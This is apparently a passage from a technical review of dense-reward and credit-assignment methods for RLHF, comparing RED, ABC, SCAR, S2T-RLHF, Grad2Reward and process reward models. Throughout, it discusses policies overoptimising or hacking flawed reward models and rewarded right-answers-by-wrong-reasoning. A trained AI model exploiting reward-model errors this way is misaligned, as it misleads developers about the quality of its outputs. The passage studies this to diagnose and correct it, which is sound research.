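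SCAR's advantage was smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and chose SCAR's in 61.2% of comparisons with the undivided run and 60.3% of those with ABC. On dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's answers in 56.3% of comparisons with the undivided run and 54.9% of those with ABC.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the gap between two responses' reward model scores to predict how often a judge should prefer the higher-scoring response. The table applies this formula to the average gain from dividing the score and compares the prediction with the judge's choices. For RED, where GPT-4 could declare a tie, each tie counts as half a win.

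| Comparison with the undivided score | Gain in average score | Predicted preference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA | 2.02 | 88% | 57% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA3 | 1.66 | 84% | 56% |
| SCAR, dialogue | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 0.10 | 53% | 53% |
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.004 | 50% | 54% |

The improvement measured by the judge roughly matched the reward model's when the gain was small, but was much smaller than the reward model's when the gain was large. Overoptimisation would produce this pattern, because a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model would raise the score without writing much better answers. But the pattern could also have more ordinary causes. The prediction assumes the same gain on every prompt, which makes it too high when gains vary, and a reward model's scores can be too far apart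 in general. Nothing in the table suggests that the division improved the answers by more than the reward model's scores indicated. The judge's result exceeded the prediction by more than a rounding error only in the last row, where the excess was four points. RED's percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each and a margin of error of about six points.

GPT-4 also compared each trained policy with the model it started from. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, ordinary PPO won 38.0% of these comparisons and lost 25.5%, a margin of 12.5 points. RED won 44.5% and lost 31.5%, a margin of 13.0 points. The reward model's estimate of the win rate rose from 69% with PPO to 84% with RED. With Qwen2.5, the margin in GPT-4's comparisons fell from 6.5 points with PPO to 5.0 with RED.

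LLaMA is the exception, with a margin that rose from 2 points under PPO to 39 under RED, by far the largest gain any judge found on this dataset. But when GPT-4 compared the two LLaMA policies directly, RED led by only 13.5 points, and nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The 37-point gain was measured against a common opponent, so the two results aren't contradictory, but they are a reason not to quote the larger figure alone.

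On TL;DR, the reward model and GPT-4 sometimes ranked policies differently. With LLaMA, ABC had a lower reward model score than PPO (0.151 against 0.218) but a larger margin over the starting model in GPT-4's evaluation (21.5 points against 15). A policy trained directly on preference pairs scored no higher than the starting model on the reward model, but its margin in GPT-4's evaluation was 31 points.

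GPT-4 ranked the responses in the Nectar dataset, so the reward model learned GPT-4's preferences. A GPT-4 judge then assessed the result. This judge can reveal where the reward model departs from those preferences, but not where GPT-4 is wrong.

For each dataset, Li's team also asked 20 people to answer ten questions by choosing the best of three responses, with more than one choice allowed. On Nectar, they chose RED's response 42.0% of the time, compared with 23.5% for PPO's. On TL;DR, they chose RED's 46.5% of the time and PPO's 36.5%. The study was small, but its results match GPT-4's ratings, in which RED's policies also wrote better responses on average than PPO's with the same training budget.

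One of the paper's examples resembles the question about Australia's capital. Asked who the first king of Belgium was, the LLaMA3 policy trained with ordinary PPO answered that Belgium has no king. The policy trained with RED correctly named Leopold I, but wrongly added that he led the Allied forces in the Hundred Days' Campaign of 1815 and gave the wrong month for his death. Both policies learned from the same reward model, so RED could not have produced the right name by correcting that model's scores. If the reward model already favoured the right answer, RED could have produced it by training the policy more effectively on those scores.

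### When helpfulness and safety conflict

RED's strangest result comes from a task with two reward models. Li and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harm separately. One model learned to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, learned to score harm. The simplest way to combine them gives each response the total

$$R_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{helpfulness} - \text{harm cost})$$

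RED uses its usual formula to divide each score separately across the response, so the combined total stays the same apart from a constant for each prompt. Some runs instead used a weight on harm that was learned during training. The table gives each result first without RED, then with it.

| Algorithm and policy | Helpfulness | Harm cost | Safe responses | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, LLaMA | 1.33 → 2.27 | 0.85 → 2.05 | 44.2% → 37.0% | 0.24 → 0.11 |
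| PPO, LLaMA | 1.68 → 1.71 | 0.67 → 0.41 | 50.3% → 54.9% | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| PPO, LLaMA3 | 14.87 → 14.24 | −0.45 → −0.77 | 58.2% → 65.3% | 7.66 → 7.50 |
| PPO with learned weight, LLaMA | 1.38 → 1.55 | −0.18 → −0.28 | 67.2% → 67.3% | different objective |
| PPO with learned weight, LLaMA3 | 15.36 → 16.57 | 0.03 → −0.10 | 51.6% → 57.3% | different objective |

In the first row, RED made the policy more helpful and considerably more harmful. The policy was trained on the combined total, not on helpfulness alone, and its combined total was 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the policy trained on the undivided total. Both scores are below the 0.28 that the model had before any of this training. This result doesn't fit overoptimisation, in which the score used for training keeps rising while the true quality falls.

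A failure of optimisation explains this better than an error in the reward models. A response that gains 0.94 in helpfulness and 1.20 in harm has a lower combined total, however RED divides it, so successful training would have made such responses less likely. Li's team says that RLOO failed to distinguish the two objectives. Overfitting to the training prompts is another possibility, since these scores come from test prompts. On Nectar, the undivided RLOO run with the same model scored 1.26 on its training prompts but only −0.08 on the test prompts.

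RED's effect with RLOO is also odd, because this algorithm usually gives every token in a response the same credit. Dividing the total among the tokens then makes no difference, and RED's constant for the prompt cancels when RLOO compares responses to the same prompt. The gap between the two runs must come from chance or from an implementation that uses the token rewards in some other way.

Safety improved in all of the other four rows. Helpfulness rose sharply in the second LLaMA3 pair in the table but fell in the first. In that first pair, which used PPO without a learned weight, the harm cost fell by 0.32 and helpfulness by 0.63, so the combined total, which was the stated goal of the optimisation, went down.

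Li's team also had GPT-4 judge the responses, telling it to put harmlessness first. In the RLOO case, GPT-4 preferred the RED policy, with 20% wins, 12% losses and 68% ties, although the cost model rated that policy as much more harmful. With RED, the margin over the starting model in GPT-4's judgments also rose, from 1.5 to 6 points. In the LLaMA3 case where the combined total fell, this margin rose from 12 to 19. With about 200 comparisons apiece, changes of 4.5 and 7 points are well within chance, so they are not good evidence that dividing the score improved the responses in ways the reward models missed.

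### Errors in the division

A division can be wrong even when the total is right. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a random amount to the reward of every token except the last. They subtracted the sum of those amounts from the last token's reward, so the total didn't change. In the hardest version, the random amounts varied as much as the token rewards. Training on Nectar with these noisy rewards still did better than training with the undivided score.

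This kind of error does little harm because it cancels over many samples. Reward-to-go is the total minus the rewards already given, so its noise comes entirely from earlier tokens and doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next. The noise does make training less precise. By the hundredth token, the accumulated noise varies about ten times as much as the noise on a single token, and a learner needs more samples to average it out.

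The test therefore shows that RED tolerates random misplacement of credit, but not that a method would tolerate systematic misplacement, such as always giving too much credit to the same kind of word. ABC's poor results on Nectar suggest that systematic errors can be more serious. The test also doesn't measure the effect of errors in the total, which Li's team held fixed. If the reward model scores every Sydney response 0.4 too high, the error is the same in every sample, so the errors don't cancel out across samples.

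*S2T-RLHF*, published in July 2026, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a score for a whole response is too noisy to divide finely, and that giving each token its own share amplifies the noise. It instead divides the score among sentences first and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence.

The first stage estimates how much each sentence affects the score. The method deletes one word from a sentence at a time, up to three versions per sentence, and records how the reward and the sentence's embedding change. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.) A regression on those changes gives each sentence an influence vector v, the direction of meaning in which the reward rises. The method then looks for a positive weight b for every sentence such that

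$$u_i\,b_i = 1, \qquad u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\,b_j$$

and gives sentence i the fraction u_i/Σu of the total. The rule comes from Nash bargaining, a theory of how to split a joint gain fairly. Suppose a response has two sentences whose influence vectors point in unrelated directions and have lengths 2 and 1. The weights are then 0.5 and 1, u is 2 for the first sentence and 1 for the second, and the sentences receive two-thirds and one-third of the score. A split by squared length would have given the first sentence four-fifths, so bargaining keeps one sentence from taking nearly everything.

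In the second stage, a small network, trained together with the policy, assigns each token a positive number, and the tokens share their sentence's reward in proportion. The training code doesn't pay these shares out as rewards. It computes one advantage for the whole response, A, and adjusts it for each token:

$$A_t = A\,\bigl[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\bigr]$$

where w_t is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, λ (a different quantity from PPO's λ) sets the strength of the adjustment, and "clip" keeps the ratio within fixed bounds. If the Sydney response has an advantage of +0.36 and λ is 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets +0.54 and a token with half the average share gets +0.27. With positive bounds, every token's advantage has the same sign as the response's. The method can decide how strongly to reinforce "Sydney" in a high-scoring response, but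 it can't discourage it.

The main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper measures instability by how much PPO's objective changes between checkpoints, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | First 1,000 steps | Steps 5,000 to 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided score | 0.0113 | 0.0111 |
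| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 |

By this measure, the two-stage method was the steadiest, but dividing among tokens alone was also steadier than not dividing at all. These differences are uncertain because the reported spread is larger than the average in every cell. KL divergence from the starting model fits the paper's argument better. Late in training, it was 0.0090 for the tokens-only policy, 0.0084 for the two-stage policy and 0.0052 for the policy trained on the undivided score.

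The team then stress-tested the first 500 updates by raising the learning rate from the usual 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5, 8 and 10 × 10⁻⁶. At each rate, the tokens-only policy drifted fastest and fluctuated most, while the two-stage method stayed smoother. Training the token network in advance didn't help, so the team attributes the stability to the limits on the division rather than to how well the network finds important tokens. The two-stage method also did nearly as well when the team replaced its bargaining step with equal shares for all sentences, which supports this explanation. That version won 51.4% of comparisons with the undivided method and lost 38.8%, compared with 53.3% and 38.3% for the full method.

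The most dramatic evidence comes from a run in the appendices at the highest of those learning rates. Under both ABC and SCAR, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run while the policy kept moving away from its starting point. ABC's KL divergence began to spike at about step 450. The two-stage method avoided this collapse. But the paper presents this as one illustrative run, and the learning rate alone can't explain the collapse. Chan's and Cao's teams used a higher rate, 14.1 × 10⁻⁶, for their dialogue experiments, and Li's team used 10 × 10⁻⁶ on Nectar. ABC underperformed in Li's experiments, but none of the three papers reports such a collapse. The run therefore shows that ABC and SCAR can fail under some combination of settings, but it doesn't show that fine division usually fails.

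The two papers' findings are compatible because they concern different errors. Li's team kept the total score fixed and added independent noise to its division, and such noise averages out. The stress tests in *S2T-RLHF* relied on the methods' own errors, which may be systematic, and used large updates, which leave less time for averaging. Neither paper added noise to the totals and then compared fine and coarse divisions, which would have tested the claim about amplification directly.

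*S2T-RLHF* lists among its limitations that dividing the reward "cannot correct reward-model misspecification, systematic bias, or preference errors". If the reward model scores an undesirable response highly, the method may carry that preference into the rewards it assigns to parts of the response.

### The missing comparison with a gold reward model

Judges who see only the finished policies can't tell whether a dense reward improved what the policy learned or just made it learn more, because a dense run that learns faster will usually have moved further from the starting model by any given step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that, in general, a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL divergence. A fair comparison therefore has to report both the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model.

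Three of the teams plotted reward against KL divergence. Chan and colleagues found that training with ABC earned more reward than training with the undivided score at almost every divergence. The undivided runs also tended to move too far from the starting model and then come part of the way back. Cao and colleagues found a similar advantage for SCAR on film reviews and took it as a sign that the improvements were genuine. For RED, Li and colleagues found that policies with higher rewards had generally moved further from their starting model. But all three plots use the reward that the policies were trained on, so they can't show whether a policy with a higher reward at the same divergence writes better responses or exploits the reward model more efficiently.

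Film reviews are a particularly poor place to look for reward-model error. *Direct Preference Optimization* used a similar sentiment task and treated its reward function as the truth. That is reasonable for comparing optimisers, since it leaves no doubt about the goal, but it makes the reward correct by definition, so there are no reward errors to find.

The comparisons with outside judges have the opposite weakness, because they don't match the KL divergence. On Nectar, RED's policy moved further from its starting model than PPO's did, especially early on. *S2T-RLHF* comes closest to a gold-model experiment. It trained against a 2-billion-parameter reward model and used a separately trained 7-billion-parameter one as a judge. The larger model preferred the two-stage method to the undivided score 51.1% of the time, and the undivided score 39.5% of the time. It also favoured the two-stage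 method on four other sets of prompts, although it sometimes preferred ABC or SCAR to that method. But the two-stage policy ended about 60% further from its starting model in KL divergence than the undivided one. The larger model also hadn't produced the labels that the smaller one was trained on, so its preferences can't be treated as the true reward.

A decisive experiment would reuse the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues to train two policies on the same proxy reward model, one with the score divided across the response and one without, and compare their gold scores at the same KL divergence. If the curves of gold score against KL divergence coincided, the division would only have changed how quickly the policy moved along the curve. If the policy trained on the divided score had a higher gold score, the division would have helped it use the same flawed score better, and if it had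 a lower one, the division would have increased exploitation of the score's flaws. None of the four papers includes this experiment, and a literature search found none elsewhere.

Chan's team warned that a more efficient method might also be more efficient at reward hacking, but there is little evidence for or against this. As a safeguard, the team suggested combining ABC with an ensemble of reward models and letting the models' disagreement influence the token rewards. Any protection would come from the extra reward models, which can change a response's total reward.

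## Tracing a score to the words that caused it

Dividing a wrong score can't correct it, but the division might show developers where the reward model went wrong. Suppose a method assigns 0.7 of the Sydney response's score of 0.9 to "the radiant harbour city". A developer could suspect from this that the reward model overvalues polish, and repair the model.

This works only if the division is faithful, meaning that it shows what the reward model responded to. A division can be faithful even when the total is wrong because the model responded to the wrong things. In that case, it should often give credit to words that don't deserve it. An unfaithful division could hide the problem by giving the credit to the city's name, where readers expect it.

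### RED's human study

Li and colleagues asked 20 people to check RED's token rewards. Nobody knows the correct reward for each token, and a response can run to more than 1,000 tokens, too many for annotators to label individually. Each annotator instead answered ten questions. Every question showed a prompt, a response and its token rewards, and asked whether the rewards reflected the significance of the most important words. The only choices were "Reasonable" and "Not Reasonable", and the annotators found 97% of the reward sequences reasonable.

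This suggests that RED usually highlights words that people also consider important. The 97% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the study reports no ratings for ABC's rewards or for randomly shuffled ones. The study also doesn't test faithfulness, because the annotators compared the rewards with their own reading of the response, not with how the reward model's score changes when the words change.

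The study also can't reveal wrong totals, because annotators weren't asked whether the response deserved its score. If RED gave "Sydney" 0.8 of the 0.9, an annotator could fairly call that reasonable because the city's name is the most important word in the answer, even though the incorrect response would still score above the correct one.

### Attention weights and missing words

ABC's attention weights may not reliably show which words caused a score. They come from the reward model's last layer, where the internal state at each position already includes information from earlier words, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the whole sentence before it. The weight also doesn't show whether the position raised or lowered the score.

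Other shortcuts based on a model's internals can fail too. *reward-lens* (Suhail B., 2026) tested linear attribution, which estimates how much each internal component adds to the final score. On about 695 preference pairs for each of two public reward models, the rank correlation between these estimates and the components' causal importance averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, whereas good estimates would have a correlation close to 1. This is only indirect evidence about ABC, because the test concerned parts of the model rather than words in the response.

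Removing words and scoring what remains tests cause more directly, but it relies on scores for broken sentences, and reward models learn mostly from complete responses. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* illustrates the procedure with a made-up example in which "I like apples" scores 2.1. Calculating each word's share of that score, its Shapley value, requires the scores of eight versions of the sentence. Seven of them have at least one word masked, such as "I [MASK] apples". The three words' shares are about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which add up to the total.

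If a method deletes "Canberra" from "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the score will probably fall because the sentence is now incomplete. It could fall just as far with a reward model that scores "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" would better test whether the score depends on the city being correct, but someone has to think of the right replacement.

RED scores the response up to each word instead of using masks. But the change in score at "Sydney" comes from scoring a text that stops there, and it may differ from how much "Sydney" affects the score of the finished response.

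### Gradients of a judge

A gradient can estimate a word's influence without the word being deleted. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. The judge is a language model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It answers True or False to each of several criteria, and a response earns a set number of points for each True.

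To divide the points, Grad2Reward calculates how the log-probability of the judge's verdict responds to each token's embedding, **e**_t. It then turns the results into shares with a softmax:

$$b_t = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} \log p(\text{verdict}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}$$

Here τ is a temperature that sets how unequal the shares are. Token t receives α_t times the points, so the total stays the same. But the softmax makes every share positive, so even a token that counted against the verdict gets some credit. Criteria that the judge answers False have no points to divide, so the method doesn't trace them to any words.

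The shares also tend to become less informative as the judge becomes more confident, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches one. This would make confident mistakes especially hard to trace. Suppose two tokens affect the judge's log-odds with strengths of 3 and 1. With τ at 1, the stronger token gets 73% of their combined credit if the judge gives its verdict a probability of 50%, but only 50.5% if that probability is 99%.

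The method worked well in training. The table gives results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, scored by a separate model with 30 billion:

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO, undivided score | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Divided by gradient size (L1 norm) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Divided by gradient size (L2 norm) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
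| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods lists the untrained model's results as those of GRPO, which uses the undivided score. This makes every gradient method look much better than GRPO. Measured against the GRPO figures in the paper's main results, dividing the score according to gradient size alone did better on two datasets and worse on the other two. Grad2Reward beat GRPO on all four, and results from a second outside grader were the same.

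These results show that the division is useful for training, not that it is faithful.

### Influence within a reasoning step

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model's score for each step. They define a token's influence as the amount by which the step's score would fall if a neutral "null" token replaced it. Measuring this exactly would take one pass through the reward model per token, so they estimate all the influences together from a gradient. Each token then receives

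$$r_i = R_s + \eta\,w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

where R_s is the step's score, I_i the token's influence and η a constant, usually 0.5. Every token gets the full step score plus a bonus, so the parts don't add up to R_s. A step of 50 tokens with a score of 1 pays out 50.5. The method also adds these rewards to the usual advantage for a correct final answer, so it changes the training objective.

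The choice of null token shows how much an attribution can depend on the substitute for a missing word. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | none | 48.0% |
| Final answer and undivided step scores | none | 50.6% |
| Token rewards | Padding token | 53.8% |
| Token rewards | Average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
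| Token rewards | All zeros | 51.4% |
| Token rewards | End-of-turn token | 50.3% |

With the end-of-turn token, the token rewards did no better than undivided step scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token affects the reward model's score by marking the response as complete. The zeros and the average are artificial inputs that the reward model was never trained on.

The formula also discards the sign of each influence, which a developer would need to find a mistake. Suppose a step scores −1, and one token has an influence of −0.6 and another +0.4. The formula gives them −1.3 and −1.2, so the token that helped the score gets almost the same penalty as the one that hurt it. A signed version would give −1.3 and −0.8, which is more informative, but it worked less well as a reward, reaching only 52.6% in training.

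The quality of the original scores mattered at least as much as their placement. Dividing the step scores among tokens raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while replacing the process reward model with the weakest of the three tested lowered it by 3.8 points.

### Matching each reward to its words

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* tested its attributions against known answers. Its method, MRTPO, handles several rewards at once, each from a program that checks one requirement, such as whether a database query runs. The policy processes its own response twice, first with all the checkers' information in the prompt and then with one checker's information removed. MRTPO measures how much the policy's prediction changes at each token, and treats the tokens where it changes most as the most relevant to that checker's reward.

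In one example, a query uses a table called "telefone" that doesn't exist. Removing the database's error message from the prompt changes the predictions mostly at that word, so that word gets a larger penalty than most others. The paper's usual setting divides half of each advantage among tokens in proportion to their relevance and the other half evenly. A token with three times the average relevance therefore gets twice the average advantage.

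Some instructions come with a known answer about where to look. If a response must end with a certain phrase, the checker reads only that phrase. The team compared these known locations with MRTPO's results on 192 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Requirement | Share of tokens that the checker reads | Share of relevance on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End phrase, satisfied | 4.4% | 39.6% |
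| Quotation marks, satisfied | 1.1% | 12.3% |
| Keyword, satisfied | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| All satisfied requirements | 10.1% | 27.6% |
| All violated requirements | 9.5% | 17.7% |

The method assigns much more relevance to the right words than an even division would, but more than two-thirds of the relevance still goes to other words. Violations are harder to locate, partly because the response may not contain the relevant words.

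Which tokens received more weight mattered in training. On database queries, MRTPO reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.6% when the same advantages were spread evenly. When the team shuffled the token weights within each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%.

MRTPO needs a checker whose information can be put into the prompt as text, which a learned reward model doesn't normally supply. MRTPO also can't trace a reward for length to particular words. Because it follows the checker's verdict, a mistake in an answer key would lead it to reinforce the wrong words. The paper warns that more efficient training also makes misspecified rewards easier to optimise.

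### Does tuning the division add outside information?

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* combines several attributions. Two come from explanation methods that mask words. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a linear model to the scores of the masked versions. The paper's outer loop tries 25 mixtures of these two attributions, attention weights and the undivided score, and briefly trains a policy on each mixture.

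The outer loop judges those policies by their average score from the same reward model on held-out prompts. This can reject a mixture that works only on the training prompts, but it can't reveal that the reward model overvalues polish. A mixture that helped the policy exploit that error would score well. The outer loop could bring in new information if people, or a program with the right answers, judged the policies instead.

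The results do include one pattern that might suggest a correction. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policies trained with SHAP and LIME alone scored slightly lower on the reward model than the undivided run did, but a GPT-4 judge preferred them more often:

| Division | Reward-model score | Wins over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% |
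| Tuned mixture with SHAP and LIME | 6.58 | 56.3% |

The paper takes this as a sign that the explanation methods avoid overfitting to the reward model. But on a second dataset, SHAP scored higher on the reward model than the undivided run did and still won less often, 53.8% against 57.6%. The undivided policy's low win rate on the first dataset may also come from the test prompts. On the prompts about helpfulness alone, which the reward model was trained to judge, that policy won 56.3% of comparisons.

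### Audits that score single words

Audits have found biases in reward models by scoring single words as complete responses, rather than by dividing a longer response's score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, a 2025 audit of ten reward models, used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Common words tended to score higher. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing and in seven when it asked for the worst. The greater frequency of positive words in English wouldn't by itself explain the result for the worst thing.

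Part of a reward model's bias may predate its preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same one-word question to compare Llama and Gemma, two families of language models from which developers build reward models. The token Llama favoured most strongly relative to Gemma was "Freedom", and the token Gemma favoured most strongly relative to Llama was "Love". This held for all three sizes of Gemma. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared one-word scores for words and tokens that appear only in the African American English versions of tasks with scores for those that appear only in the Standard American English versions of the same tasks.

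One-word answers make a reward model's errors easy to see because no other text in the response affects the score. But they are unlike most of what the model scores in training, and a word's score on its own may not match its effect on a paragraph's score.

Other audits look for patterns larger than a word. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* breaks the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter reward model into features that people can interpret, then finds the ones that move the reward most. One feature penalised web addresses, and a reader commented on the post that a reward model shouldn't have learned this. The attribution may have been faithful to the model, which let the reader see that the reward was wrong.

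### From finding a bias to repairing it

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes how to find and correct a reward model's errors. A separate model first explains why the reward model prefers some responses to others. The developers keep the explanations that cite features unrelated to quality, such as ornate descriptions. They then rewrite rejected responses to include these features, changing as little else as possible, and fine-tune the reward model to keep preferring the better response.

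For the question about Australia, developers could add the description of the radiant harbour to the wrong answer, "Sydney", and pair it with the plain correct answer, "Canberra". Fine-tuning on such pairs, with the better response labelled in each, would raise Canberra's score above that of the polished Sydney response. The fine-tuning corrects the error, and the explanation only helps the developers choose which pairs to make.

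*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added short phrases naming a demographic group to the start of prompts and found racial and gender bias in how reward models scored the responses. The bias appeared across model architectures, which suggested that the training data was the source, and the paper addressed it by augmenting that data.

Developers can also edit a reward model without retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with a chosen surface feature, then cancels their effect when the model compares two responses. This can change which response scores higher. But *BiasReducer* points out that existing editing methods apply a fixed correction to a bias someone specified in advance.

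## Part scores that bring in new information

A dense reward can correct a wrong total when its part scores come from a person, a checker or another model that has examined the parts. Whether it does depends on which mistakes the new evidence can reveal, and some kinds of evidence take a lot of resources to collect.

### Marking false sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. The annotators highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text, highlighted claims that the supplied reference passages didn't support, and noted missing information. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons), the factual model gives +1 or −1 to each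 sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer once. The weights on the three models' scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

With these weights, and leaving completeness aside, the ranking of the two answers about Australia's capital reverses. "Sydney, the radiant harbour city, is Australia's capital" has three sub-sentences. If the relevance model gives −1 to the harbour phrase and +1 to the other two, they contribute 0.3 × (1 − 1 + 1) = 0.3. The sentence is false, which subtracts 0.5 and brings the total to −0.2. The plain Canberra answer scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. But if the factual model misses the error, the Sydney answer also scores 0.8.

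The real factual model was correct on 77.8% of sentences. It caught more than 80% of the errors in direct answers to the question but often made mistakes on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. The relevance model was correct on 69.6% of sub-sentences.

Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as collecting overall preferences by comparing four answers to a question in pairs. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall. A reward model trained on the overall preferences correctly predicted 57.2% of held-out comparisons, while the completeness model correctly predicted 70.9% of comparisons about completeness.

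Human evaluators found fewer factual errors after training with the detailed labels than after training with preferences. Overall, on 200 test questions, they preferred the answers from detailed-label training 30.5% of the time and those from preference training 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment changed both the labels and the placement of the reward, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

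Adding several part scores can create new errors in the total. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers became about 76% longer and copied large parts of the reference passages, because nothing else penalised the extra text.

The paper also includes an experiment on toxic text that uses no new labels. An existing toxicity classifier scores the text after each sentence, and the policy receives the change in score as its reward. RED uses the same calculation, so the total reward stays the same apart from a constant. Average toxicity still fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 with a single score at the end. That result shows an effect on learning speed, and only the question-answering experiment tests part scores that add new information.

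### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so a check of the final answer gives full marks, and any division of those marks rewards crossing out digits. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. A person who labels each step would mark the crossing-out in 16/64 as a mistake even though the final answer is right.

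Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. A process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so the step labels change the total. If the steps of the 16/64 solution get 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.045. A sound solution with 0.95 for each of three steps scores 0.857.

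To save effort, the team mostly labelled solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They did not use the scores for reinforcement learning. With a reward model trained on step labels, this method solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it solved 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

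Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model replaced the annotators and labelled the same solutions in two ways. One small model learned from step labels up to the first mistake, another from a single label for whether the large model had judged every step correct, and a third from the answer key. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and the answer key worked worst.

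The answer key did worse than the single label at least partly because it rewards solutions like the one for 16/64. The step labels did better than the single label because they also showed where the mistake was. Jia and colleagues' theorem on outcome labels is compatible with this gap, since it ignores polynomial differences in the amount of data.

Step labels matter less on easier problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often solutions to primary-school problems contained a wrong step despite having the right answer. The best previous result was 14.0%. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone achieved at best 12.1%, or 3.7% when a reward model then picked the best of 96 solutions. The best method that used step labels in reinforcement learning achieved 3.8%.

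The lowest rate in the paper, 3.4%, came from combining a reward model trained only on final answers with a policy first trained on human-written solutions. Raters disagreed enough about individual steps that 3.4% and 3.8% are effectively the same. Uesato and colleagues found that this kind of reward model's predictions matched human step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

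Human step labels are expensive, and *StepWiser* (2025) calls them generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets. Reward models trained on them also make mistakes. In one of Lightman's problems, Alice and Bob each have the same five balls, all of different colours. Alice moves one of hers to Bob's set, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the two sets match again is 1/3, because two of Bob's six balls are the colour Alice moved. The process reward model accepted a faulty step in a solution that counted only one of those two balls and answered 1/6.

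### Scoring a step by finishing the response many times

Developers can also produce step scores without human annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and compared the resulting answers with the answer key. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a quantity by random sampling. The soft score for step i is the share of continuations that end correctly:

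$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here N is the number of continuations, a_j is the answer that continuation j reaches, and a* is the correct answer. The hard score is 1 if any continuation reaches a* and 0 otherwise. A process reward model is trained to predict these scores, so continuations don't have to be sampled during reinforcement learning. With hard scores, the process reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on primary-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while a reward model for whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

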